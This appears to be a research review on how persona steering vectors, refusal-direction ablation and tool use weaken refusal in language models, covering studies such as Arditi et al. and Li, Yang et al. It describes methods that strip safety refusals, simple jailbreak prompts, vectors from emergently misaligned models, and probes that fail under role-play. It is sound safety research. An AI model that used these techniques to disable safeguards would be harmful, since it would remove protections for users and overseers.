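| Persona by steering, lowest to highest | 0.087–0.818 | 0.095–0.117 | 0.013–0.445 | 0.015–0.052 |

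With system prompts, the four models largely agreed on which personas were dangerous, and careless and callous characters ranked near the top. Rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.96. Steering, by contrast, was by far the most damaging method on Llama, but on the other three models it was, on average, much less damaging than system prompting.

The most surprising case is the Conscientious Cooperator, a persona high in conscientiousness and agreeableness. When Llama was given this persona in a system prompt, 3.7% of its answers were unsafe, close to the neutral rate. Steering Llama toward the same two traits raised this to 81.8%, the highest rate of any persona and well above the 66.2% for the mixture of dark traits. The rate rose in all eight domains, and under steering it ranged from 54% on emotional manipulation to 100% on violence.

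When asked how to plagiarise without getting caught, the prompted Cooperator politely declined. The steered Cooperator called plagiarism "a vital aspect of academic and professional work" and began a numbered list of strategies. On the same question, the version prompted for low conscientiousness gave vague, reluctant tips, while the version steered toward it refused.

The vector may actually have made the model more conscientious and cooperative, and the model may have applied these qualities to the harmful task. Li, Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that the vector strengthens helpfulness until it overrides safety. If so, the model kept much of the assistant's manner even when it stopped refusing. The researchers did not ask the steered models who they were, so the experiment gives no evidence about how those models would describe themselves.

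### Did the steering simply push harder?

A steering vector might do more harm than a prompt because it imposes the personality more strongly. Li, Yang and colleagues tested this on Llama in two ways.

The first test varied the steering strength, α, from 0.25 to 2 for five personas. At 0.25, the average attack success rate was 0.113, lower than under system prompting, but the personas ranked in almost the reverse order (a rank correlation of −0.90). At every strength, the Cooperator was at least as dangerous as the low-conscientiousness persona. With only five personas, though, swapping two of them in the ranking can change the correlation considerably. Across all 24 steered personas at α = 1, the reversal is much weaker, with a rank correlation of −0.37 that is not significant by conventional standards.

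In the second test, the researchers matched steering to prompting by how strongly the personality came through. They had a judge rate the Big Five traits in answers to 50 everyday questions, and looked for the α at which steered answers showed the target traits about as strongly as prompted ones. The best overall match was α = 1, the value they had already used. At that strength, 81.8% of the Cooperator's answers were still unsafe when steered, compared with 3.8% when prompted. The match was looser for this persona than for the others, with a gap of 0.41 on a scale from −2 to 2, but that seems far too small to explain the difference in unsafe answers.

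In a further control, neutral sample dialogues with no persona lowered the unsafe rate slightly, from 3.3% to 2.8%, so part of the few-shot method's apparent safety comes from the harmless examples themselves. The Cooperator's unsafe answers at α = 1 were structured and on topic, so incoherent text does not explain its result. Incoherence may inflate the unsafe rate for the dark-trait mixture, whose steered output sometimes contained fragments of harmful content in disordered text.

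Li, Yang and colleagues also argue that prompting and steering act through separate internal pathways. They found that, at the layers they consider critical for safety, the two prompting methods produced similar activations (cosines of 0.83 to 0.92), while steering and prompting produced dissimilar ones (0.11 to 0.20). However, the comparison appears to have used α = 4, four times the strength in the main experiment, and a larger shift would reduce the similarity whether or not the pathways are separate.

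### How much the overlap explains on Llama

If overlap with the refusal direction causes the damage, a trait's cosine similarity with that direction should predict which pole of the trait is dangerous. The single-trait personas on Llama are a direct test of this.

| Trait | Mean cosine with refusal | Attack success, steered high | Attack success, steered low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.164 | 0.772 | 0.295 |
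| Agreeableness | −0.105 | 0.723 | 0.453 |
| Openness | −0.090 | 0.810 | 0.407 |
| Extraversion | −0.025 | 0.480 | 0.625 |
| Neuroticism | +0.079 | 0.087 | 0.625 |

The sign of a trait's overlap with the refusal direction correctly predicts how steering changes safety for four traits and is wrong only for extraversion, where the overlap is close to zero. High neuroticism is the only high pole that points toward refusal, and steering toward it produces by far the safest behaviour.

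Every number in the last two columns exceeds the neutral rate of 0.033, which the overlap does not explain. Steering toward low conscientiousness pushes the activations toward refusal, so it should have made the model safer, but unsafe answers became about nine times as common. Something else about steering must also weaken refusal on this model. Cao and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which even random vectors weakened refusal, which suggests that refusal partly depends on activations staying in their usual range. Li, Yang and colleagues report no random-vector control, so their results cannot separate this general disruption from the effect of the traits.

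They treat the geometric account as specific to Llama and incomplete even for that model. On Qwen3.5-9B, the five cosines have the same signs as on Llama, but the effects of combined traits are far from additive. Steering toward high conscientiousness, high extraversion or low agreeableness alone produced unsafe answers at most 5% of the time, but steering toward all three together produced them 44.5% of the time.

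### Robust models, or barely steered ones?

Li, Yang and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B toward 24 different personas, some of them exact opposites, and all gave unsafe rates between 0.095 and 0.117. The unsteered neutral rate was 0.107. They suggest that Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B have safety mechanisms that resist steering, but the Gemma results support a simpler possibility, that the vectors had almost no effect.

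All four models received vectors of length 1 at α = 1, although activation lengths vary widely between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports average lengths at the steered layer of about 35 for a Llama model, 772 for a Gemma model and 1,577 for a Qwen model. A vector of length 1 is therefore nearly 3% of the average activation length in Llama, 0.13% in Gemma and 0.06% in Qwen. Li, Yang and colleagues may have used different models, so these percentages only indicate how much the relative strength of steering could differ between models.

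*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) shows that a steering dose that works on one model can have little effect on another. A fixed dose that steered an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model changed 13 of 1,624 answers from Gemma-3-4B, while a random vector changed 12. After the researchers scaled the dose to Gemma's own activations, 118 answers changed.

There is more direct evidence for Qwen3.5-27B. When Cao and colleagues added the insecure-code vector to this model, it had almost no effect at α = 1 but made harmful answers common at α = 2.5. Their vector was different and kept its original length, so the two α scales aren't comparable. Still, some steering can clearly overcome the model's safety training, and a low rate of harmful answers at one weak setting is little evidence of robustness.

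The intervention layers also differ. On Llama, the researchers steered eight layers, 8 to 15 of 32. Their formula for the larger models spreads the eight layers more widely. On Gemma, they range from layer 20 to layer 42 of 62, well past the middle of the network. This could weaken or strengthen the effect.

The matching test on everyday questions would settle much of this. If steered Gemma sounded conscientious or callous on harmless prompts while its refusals held, that would be evidence of robustness. Li, Yang and colleagues ran the test only on Llama, so for now the apparent robustness of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B is better read as a failure to steer them. That reading doesn't apply to Qwen3.5-9B, where steering toward some personas raised the unsafe rate sharply. The Cooperator's rate was 0.075 when prompted and 0.235 when steered.

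### Two reasoning models

Reasoning before answering did not prevent the failures, even though it might help a model notice that a request is harmful and recover. Li, Yang and colleagues tested ten of the personas on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, which both write out their reasoning. With the two prompting methods combined, 17.9% of DeepSeek's answers and 15.2% of QwQ's were unsafe.

For steering, the researchers raised α to 4. The Cooperator was again the least safe persona on DeepSeek, with 60.0% unsafe answers, compared with 25.6% for the dark-trait mixture and 9.4% for low conscientiousness. In a smaller check at α = 1, the Cooperator still gave more unsafe answers than low conscientiousness, at 51.2% compared with 33.8%.

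The neutral persona, which is the baseline for these figures, produced 28.8% unsafe answers on DeepSeek. Li, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the high coefficient, but by their own formula a persona with five moderate traits has no vector to add, so the coefficient should have had no effect. The nine other personas averaged 21.7%, so steering on DeepSeek did not generally raise the rate, and the evidence of harm comes mainly from the Cooperator.

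Under steering, 9.3% of QwQ's answers were unsafe, compared with a neutral rate of 9.4%, and the rate varied little between personas. Gemma's results were similarly flat, but QwQ showed some sign that the steering had an effect. In both reasoning models, QwQ and DeepSeek, sentences that justified complying became much more common, at about 7.7 per reasoning trace. QwQ's traces also contained more references to policy and more reversals back toward refusal than DeepSeek's. These counts come from keyword patterns that nobody checked by hand, so they are only suggestive, but they make QwQ a better candidate for real resistance than Gemma.

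### Predicting the damage and trying to remove it

The trait experiments have too few vectors to show how reliably overlap predicts harm. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) compared a wider set of behaviours in six models: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. The behaviours included sycophancy, openness, hallucination, claiming self-awareness and opposing LGBTQ rights. They built each vector by contrasting two versions of a multiple-choice question that differed only in the letter of the chosen answer.

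Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. The researchers also tried two simple jailbreaks, one that forbade the model to apologise or refuse and one that made it begin with a set phrase. When they added one of these, steering had larger effects, with some vectors raising the rate by as much as 57 points and others lowering it by as much as 50. On Qwen2.5-14B, steering toward self-awareness raised the rate from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak, and adding a jailbreak raised it to 80%.

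For each vector, Li, Fastowski and colleagues calculated how fast the attack success rate rose with steering strength, and compared this slope with the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction. With the set-phrase jailbreak, cosine similarity explained at least 85% of the variance in slope in five of the six models, but 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. They chose this jailbreak for the main analysis because it showed the clearest effect, so 85% is probably near the high end of what to expect.

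This overlap with the refusal direction also affected harmless requests. The self-awareness vector, which points against refusal, reduced mistaken refusals, while the anti-LGBTQ vector, which points toward refusal, sharply increased them. A vector may therefore lower the attack success rate just by making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

The relationship was steeper in larger models, and Li, Fastowski and colleagues infer that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap. But they did not scale the steering vectors to a common length, so the slope could also be steeper because the larger models were steered more strongly.

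If the overlap causes the harm, removing it should reduce the harm. Before steering, the researchers applied directional ablation to each vector, which removes the part that lies along r. In the toy example, this turns (−0.28, 0.96) into (0, 0.96), so steering leaves the refusal coordinate at 3. In the five larger models, ablation typically reduced the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25%. With the set-phrase jailbreak on Qwen2.5-14B, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

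The cosine between a trait vector and the refusal direction is a good warning sign of weakened refusal, but that single direction accounts for only a small part of the effect. Li, Fastowski and colleagues offer two explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, so a vector at right angles to one of them can still disturb the others. Because the network is nonlinear, later layers may also turn the vector back into a push against refusal after its overlap with the refusal direction has been subtracted. The general disruption seen in Llama-3.1-8B would be a third explanation, because subtracting the overlap leaves most of the vector in place.

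### A learned correction

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, use a method called CAST to search for the direction whose removal from the steering vector best preserves refusal, instead of assuming that the known refusal direction is the right one to remove. The corrected vector must produce nearly the same text as the original vector on prompts about the target behaviour, and it must not increase refusals of harmless requests.

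The experiments tested steering vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction by humans), power-seeking and self-awareness in three models. The figures below are attack success rates at α = 1, averaged over the three behaviours and seven scenarios, one with plain requests and six with different jailbreaks.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
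| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| CAST | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The worst cases also improved. On Llama, the most damaging combination of behaviour and jailbreak reached 51.2% with the original vector, 51.4% after the refusal direction was removed, and 8.3% with CAST. The correction also worked on the three jailbreaks that were not used in the search.

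On average, the corrected vectors kept 88% of their intended effect on Qwen2.5-14B and had a slightly stronger effect than the originals on the other two models. Both constraints mattered. For the corrigibility vector on Llama, removing the limit on false refusals raised their rate to 13 percentage points above the unsteered model's, and removing both constraints raised it to 50 points above.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is largely separable from the useful part. The results support a slightly weaker claim, that a damaging vector often has another close to it with much the same intended effect and little harm to safety. On both Qwen models, CAST pushed the attack success rate below that of the unsteered model, so it must have strengthened refusal as well as undone damage. Li and Kasneci point out that its objective rewards this. The direction it finds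 may be partly one that offsets the harm, rather than the harm's original source.

Adding or subtracting the original vectors also made Llama-3.1-8B less safe. With the jailbreak that forbids refusals, the attack success rate rose by 36.7 points at α = 1.5 and by 13.2 at −1.5. This fits the trait results on the same model, where steering toward either pole of any trait increased unsafe answers. It is further evidence that refusal in this model is sensitive to more than one direction.

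### Vectors from misaligned models

The vectors so far all came from contrasts with no explicit connection to harm. Researchers can also derive vectors from a model that bad training data has corrupted. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues asked whether the activation changes behind this effect would cause the same broad misbehaviour in a model that never had the fine-tuning.

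Steering Qwen3.5-27B with a vector from a model fine-tuned on insecure code made it give more harmful answers in all 16 categories of two benchmarks, including fraud, disinformation and malware. Vectors from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects. A vector from fine-tuning on secure code did not produce a comparable increase, so the misconduct in the training data seems to matter, not just the fine-tuning itself.

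Steering toward a personality trait increased harmful answers in six models. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, coherent harmful answers rose from 1.6% to 57.5% on Qwen2.5-32B, from 2.2% to 20.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.9% to 11.2% on Gemma-3-12B. Steering produced more of these answers than fine-tuning in every model, but the comparison favours steering because the researchers used α = 3, while α = 1 reproduces the average shift that fine-tuning caused at the chosen layers.

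In some of these experiments, the steering lasted only while the model read the prompt and wrote the first three tokens after it. That may be enough because refusals tend to start immediately, with words like "I cannot". Once a model has begun to comply, it can finish the answer without further steering.

Both benchmarks consist of direct requests for harmful help, so the results mainly show a broad loss of refusal. The term "emergent misalignment", however, originally described fine-tuned models that could still refuse harmful requests but gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that meaning because it uses ordinary questions. The researchers took a model fine-tuned to give unsafe medical advice, subtracted its average activations on safe answers from those on unsafe answers, and added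 the difference to the activations of the original Qwen2.5-14B. The steered model gave unsafe advice on other topics as well as medicine.

Steering had the strongest effect at middle layers and often had little effect at early or late ones. When Mukherjee and colleagues restricted fine-tuning to later layers, the model still learned to give bad medical advice but spread it less to other topics. They found no such trend for steering, so we cannot infer from the layer where a vector works best which layers to train to keep a bad trait contained.

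*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) adds that researchers may still be able to induce traits that the usual persona-vector method cannot extract from a model. In at least one case, a vector from a related fine-tuned version supplied the missing direction. A trait that seems absent from the trained assistant may therefore only be hard to elicit with prompts. The same audit found that traits a model shows by default tend to persist when researchers combine them with others, and that traits cancelled each other out only when both depended on steering.

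### The same trait in another character

Researchers usually extract trait vectors while the model is acting as the default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* tests whether these vectors carry over to other personas by extracting them again after prompting the model to adopt a different one. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness depended substantially on the active persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also corresponded to differences in how steering changed behaviour and in the performance of probes, which are simple classifiers that read a trait from the activations.

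A probe for deceptive or hostile traits that is based on vectors from the default assistant could become less accurate as the model drifts into another character, which is when monitoring is most needed. The overlap between a trait vector and the refusal direction might also change with the persona, so a vector that is safe to add to the default assistant may not be safe to add during role-play.

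Some directions depend less on the character. The direction that controlled the assistant's choices between tasks also worked in other personas. But that result came from a different method, so researchers would need to make both measurements in the same model to know whether personas are more alike in how they choose than in how they represent traits.

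## The refusal direction and what removing it takes away

The refusal direction became well known through *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing one direction from each model's activations largely stopped the refusals and made unsafe answers common. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

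Removing the direction seemed to change little else. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Some of its questions are about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. Preliminary experiments also found no change in the models' chat personality. If that holds up, a model can stop refusing requests and otherwise remain the same assistant.

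The refusal direction also seems to matter when nobody edits the activations. Some jailbreaks append a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request. In a small Qwen model, one such string reduced the activations' component along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length did not. This check covered only one model and one string.

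### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. It is sufficient if adding it makes a model refuse a request it would otherwise answer, and necessary if removing it makes the model stop refusing a request it would otherwise decline.

Neither test is conclusive. A large enough push might cause refusals by a route that the model never uses by itself, and an ablation might stop refusals by breaking the text. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, handle the second problem by counting only coherent answers. With M = 1 for a refusal and Q = 1 for a coherent answer (each is otherwise 0), their two scores are:

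score for adding = average of M × Q

score for removing = average of (1 − M) × Q

Requiring coherent output can completely change whether removing a direction counts as a success. Reblitz-Richardson tried three candidate directions on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. Removing one stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Removing another replaced 4% of refusals with coherent answers, and removing the third replaced none.

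Models that stay coherent after the direction is removed also differ in how much their refusals depend on it. On the same set of harmful requests, removing the direction cut the refusal rate from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. Even in OLMo-3, the result depended on how the direction was removed. A more limited removal changed the outcome for 50 of 100 requests, and 33 of those changes were from compliance to refusal. Random directions of the same size changed no outcomes, so the refusal direction clearly affects the decision, but removing it doesn't always make the model more likely to comply.

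Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, finds no uniform trend toward newer models keeping more refusal after such removal than their predecessors.

### Why the result suggested shallow training

Arditi and colleagues took their result as a sign that safety fine-tuning is brittle. Developers put considerable effort into teaching a model to refuse, and a simple edit undid most of that training without noticeably damaging the model. Reblitz-Richardson similarly argues that post-training adds a thin control on top of a model that understands much more than the control uses.

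Refusal in OLMo-3 looks mostly like a product of post-training. Reblitz-Richardson extracted the nearest equivalent of the refusal direction from the base model and found that its cosine similarity to the final model's direction was 0.155, about twice what a matched random comparison would produce but still low. The base model's direction also came no closer to the final one late in pretraining.

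Other evidence suggests that refusal originates before post-training. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kissane and colleagues showing that base models already refuse a substantial number of requests, and that refusal directions from chat models also work on them. The two findings are compatible, since a base model could respond to a direction that it rarely produces on its own. Post-training might build a new trigger for behaviour that the model could already produce.

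"Shallow" can also mean either that refusal is easy to remove or that the decision to refuse draws on little of the information the model encodes. The ablation results show the first directly for many models. Ablation can't establish the second, because a decision based on a rich assessment of the request might still pass through a narrow channel just before the answer. Cutting that channel would stop the refusals without revealing much about the assessment. In OLMo-3, for instance, moral judgement is almost unchanged after ablation.

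Refusal is easy to remove for people who can edit the model, but this is little evidence of how well it holds up against a user who can only type prompts.

### Where ablation leaves the activations

As Marshall and colleagues point out, plain ablation sets the component along the refusal direction to zero, which may be far from its usual value on harmless requests. Their corrected ablation is one setting of a more general formula. If m₀ is the component's average on harmless requests and m₁ its average on harmful ones, they set it to:

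m₀ + α(m₁ − m₀)

Setting α to 0 gives the corrected ablation, and setting it to 1 gives the usual value for harmful requests. The formula is affine, meaning linear with a constant added.

Suppose m₀ is 4 and m₁ is 9. Setting the component to zero then corresponds to α = −0.8. Plain ablation overshoots the harmless average by 4 units, when the gap between the harmful and harmless averages is only 5, so it doesn't make a harmful request look harmless. If m₀ were close to zero, plain ablation and the corrected version would do nearly the same thing.

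This may explain why plain ablation works on many transformers but produced gibberish on the RWKV model. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that ablation was a much stronger intervention on that model than on Llama 2. For the models that Arditi and colleagues tested, the stable benchmark scores suggest that setting the component along the refusal direction to zero usually did little damage. The affine account doesn't overturn the 2024 result, but it is another reason not to treat every lost refusal as evidence that the direction is necessary for refusal.

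The correction also gives more predictable control than addition. Because addition preserves the gap between harmful and harmless requests, the same steering strength can produce different outcomes for the two. With the affine method, α = 0 made Llama 3 8B answer both a harmful and a harmless request, and α = 1 made it refuse both. Control was imperfect across the ten models in the study, which could mean that a single direction doesn't capture all of refusal.

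### One direction or several?

Chat models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. For example, a question may be incomplete, ask for something the model can't do, or assume that the model has a body. Joad and colleagues extracted a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety and content policy clustered together, as did those for incomplete or impossible requests.

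Adding almost any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect. On one test, unsteered Gemma refused half of the prompts it should decline and half of those it should answer, and every direction raised both rates above 90%. At that steering strength the model refuses nearly everything, so the similarity is partly a ceiling effect. With weaker steering, Joad and colleagues found the same trade-off between the two rates, though refusals rose more gradually for some non-safety directions. The direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B was a clear exception, leaving both rates at about 50%.

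The directions differed more in how the model refused. Steering with the direction for requests that treat the model as human made it say that it isn't human. The safety directions made it talk about harm and illegality, and the direction for incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion. Part of the assistant's self-description therefore appears in its refusals, and steering can bring it out or replace it.

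Removing the safety direction was more selective than adding it. Joad and colleagues report that removing it made safety refusals collapse, while the model still refused 30% to 50% of incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported or humanising requests. In a test that pooled all 11 categories, however, removing the same direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals, while removing a component common to all the categories reversed 70% to 87%.

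Simple geometry could produce this difference between adding and removing. Suppose that later layers read refusal along a direction w, and that an experimenter intervenes along r, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 between the two. Adding r moves the activation along w half as far as adding w would, so doubling the strength makes up the difference. But if the refusal signal is s·w, removing its component along r leaves:

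s(1 − 0.5²) = 0.75s

Plain ablation leaves three quarters of the signal and has no strength setting to increase. Several directions can therefore pass the test for sufficiency even if the model uses only one of them, so passing it is weak evidence of a separate mechanism.

Joad and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to explain the overlap. They find a small core of latents that many kinds of refusal share, plus a long tail of latents specific to a topic or style. Each of the 11 directions would then be a different mixture of the same core and parts of the tail.

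Wang and colleagues ask how many directions an experimenter needs to control refusal reliably. For k perpendicular directions of length 1, removal becomes:

h → h − (h·r₁)r₁ − … − (h·rₖ)rₖ

Steering dimensionality here means the number of directions, k, at which control stops improving. For refusals triggered by safety training, it was one in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. That direction wasn't unique, since all three ways of extracting it gave reliable control on Qwen, and two of the three did on Llama.

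Wang and colleagues got a very different result when the model refused because the prompt told it to decline every request. They could not control this behaviour with up to five directions. Removing the directions did not stop the refusals on Llama, and on Qwen it also damaged the text. Removing the safety direction had little effect on these refusals either. They conclude that refusal has a richer geometry outside safety settings. However, a model that declines a harmless question because it was told to is following an instruction, and its activations may reflect that ability more than any general tendency to refuse. The study covers two small models, with 50 prompts in each ablation setting, so its evidence for the contrast is stronger than its evidence for the explanation.

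### When refusal becomes deflection

A model can stop producing "I cannot" and still not comply. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested this in Gemma-2-9B with harmful requests and with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" They removed sparse-autoencoder latents associated with each kind of prompt, rather than a single direction, and had a second model classify the answers as refusals, deflections or neither.

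| Answers to 20 prompts | Refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about itself, before | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Questions about itself, after | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Harmful requests, before | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful requests, after | 14 | 1 | 5 |

On questions about itself, the model mostly replaced open refusals with deflections. The share of answers that a classifier flagged for refusal phrases fell from 100% to 35%, but a judge's ratings of how fully the answers complied barely changed. Someone counting only phrases would have wrongly concluded that the model had become far more willing to disclose its instructions.

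This pattern was weaker for harmful requests. Only one of the six lost refusals in the table became a deflection. When the researchers intervened later in the network, three of the five lost refusals became deflections, with the model warning that a request was dangerous instead of declining it outright. Deflection therefore can't account for the unsafe answers that Arditi and colleagues found, especially since they used a separate classifier to check for harmful content. The exact proportions are unreliable because the experiment used one model family and 20 prompts of each kind.

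Adding a direction can also change the wording of a refusal without changing the decision to refuse. When Khindkar and Povarova asked the model about itself and added the direction for harmful content, it still refused but used about four times as many words and phrases about harm and safety. Random directions had no such effect. Without steering, Gemma introduced itself by name as an AI assistant when asked to reveal its safety guidelines. With steering, it left out the introduction and refused to give information that could harm others.

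### Refusal in conversation and in tool use

All the experiments so far tested refusal in conversation. Many models now also use tools, for instance to send messages or edit files, and this alone weakens refusal. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful requests in different settings, without steering.

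| Refusal rate | Conversation | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 55% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 72% | 61% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73% | 64% | 45% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 86% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 89% | 79% |

Making a relevant tool available lowered refusal in every model, even when the instructions asked for an answer in prose. Models that looked almost identical in conversation differed widely once they could use tools. In a separate test about disclosing private information, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 0.4%.

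The models still detected harm in tool use. A direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in conversation also ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 76% to 91% of the time in tool use. But it took more harm to trigger a refusal there. At the same harm reading, models were more likely to refuse in conversation than in tool use, and the gap was widest for requests with the lowest readings.

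Rodríguez and colleagues then removed increasing amounts of the refusal direction, using requests that the model refused in both conversation and tool use. In every model where they could measure both settings, refusal broke with less removal in tool use than in conversation. They call this result suggestive because the direction may fit one setting better than the other. An attack that changes only the text of the request avoids that problem, and it also broke refusals more often in tool use in all seven models tested.

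Two explanations fit these results. Rodríguez and colleagues favour the first, that refusal in tool use might rely on a partly separate mechanism. In the seven dense models, the neurons that contributed most to the harm signal in one setting mattered less in the other. Alternatively, the mechanism could be largely shared, but requests could exceed the refusal threshold by less in tool use, so that a smaller dose of ablation brings them below it. Because the threshold is higher in tool use, this is likely for at least some requests, even among those that the model initially refused in both settings. Comparing the doses needed for requests that start equally far above their thresholds would help to distinguish the two explanations.

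## What remains of moral judgement and other dispositions once refusal is removed

A model that stops refusing harmful requests may have lost its values or only that one behaviour. In OLMo-3-7B the loss looks narrow, since Reblitz-Richardson's ablation ended the model's refusals but lowered its moral-judgement score by only 0.02, or one scenario on a 48-scenario test. In a separate comparison across models, the same kind of ablation raised OLMo-3's score from 0.75 to 0.79, a gain of two scenarios.

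### When each disposition forms

Reblitz-Richardson tracked moral representations through training by taking the difference between mean activations on morally charged and neutral text for each of three collections: stories about people's actions, fables, and everyday statements about conduct. In one illustrative pair, a woman returns the extra change a cashier gave her by mistake, while in the neutral version she only counts her change. The three directions span a small region of the activation space, called the moral subspace.

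OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from throughout its training, which show when this subspace settles. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the subspace already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 to its form at the end of pretraining, and this later rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees (cosine 0.757), and the later stages of post-training left it there. The refusal direction, by contrast, bears little resemblance to its precursor in the base model (cosine 0.155).

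Across post-training, the figures are 0.757 for the moral subspace and 0.155 for refusal. This large difference supports Reblitz-Richardson's view that post-training reorients an existing moral representation but builds most of the refusal direction. Comparing 0.999 with 0.155 exaggerates the contrast, because the 0.999 covers only pretraining, when refusal's precursor also stabilizes.

The moral subspace also captures less than the word "values" suggests. It separates text about moral matters from other text, so a fable about greed and a story about honesty both count as moral content. A probe detected such content with 100% accuracy at every stage of training, and again after ablation. The probe could still score 100% after a small loss, and a model could recognise a moral question while judging it badly. The evidence that judgement survives therefore comes mostly from the 48 scenarios.

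### What the refusal decision depends on

Refusal could still rely on moral representations that formed before it. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson ran a patching experiment on OLMo-3, which copies part of the model's activations on one request into its run on another. The requests came in matched pairs with opposite outcomes, such as embezzling an employer's money and managing it honestly. With h_A and h_B for the activations on the two requests, the patch is:

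h_A → h_A + P(h_B − h_A)

P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along a chosen set of directions. If P keeps everything, the patch has its full effect. Restricting P to moral directions shows how much of that effect they carry:

R = (change with the restricted patch) / (change with the full patch)

Reblitz-Richardson calculated R for refusal from the activation's component along the refusal direction, and R for moral judgement from its component along a direction that separates approving from disapproving answers.

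| Moral directions in the patch | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R for moral judgement | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| R for refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

As the patch included more moral directions, it carried more of the effect on judgement, but its share of the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Roughly three quarters of what moves refusal therefore lies outside the moral subspace. Patching only the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests gave an R of 0.33 for refusal, close to the plateau. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusal depends on a harm cue and only slightly on the other moral content that informs the model's judgements.

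This would explain the ablation result. If the refusal decision uses little of the representation the model uses to tell right from wrong, an edit can remove the decision without disturbing that representation.

The harm direction also leaves about two thirds of the effect unexplained, so the evidence that refusal depends on harm is weaker than the evidence that it does not depend on most other moral content. Some of the unexplained effect may come from the form of the request. In Gemma-2-9B, Khindkar and Povarova found that the early-layer features tied to refusing harmful requests mostly had labels such as "step-by-step guides" and "chemical reactions". Near the end of the network, the labels were about apologies and safety warnings. Such labels are often unreliable, but a model that responds to cues like these could refuse a request without assessing the act itself.

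Even the gap between refusal and judgement is provisional. The refusal figures come from 42 pairs of requests, and the one confidence interval for the gap, −0.07 to 0.39, includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving the gap would take about 140 pairs. The gap also depends on which layer is patched. At layer 12 instead of layer 16, R was 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement.

### Where the separation breaks down

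Other models don't all follow OLMo-3. The table gives R at layer 12 for OLMo-3 and Llama, and at the middle layer for Qwen.

| | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R for refusal | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| R for moral judgement | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Refusal rate, before and after ablation | 57.5%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 90%, 47.5% |
| Judgement score, before and after ablation | 0.75, 0.79 | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.75, 0.60 |

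In Llama, moral directions account for nearly all of the effect on refusal, about the same share as for judgement. Ablation also did the most damage in Llama, which kept about half of its refusals but got seven more of the 48 scenarios wrong. Random ablations of the same size left its judgement score at about 0.75, as did ablating a direction for the assistant's voice. At half strength, the ablation lowered the judgement score by 8 points, while the refusal rate was still 90%.

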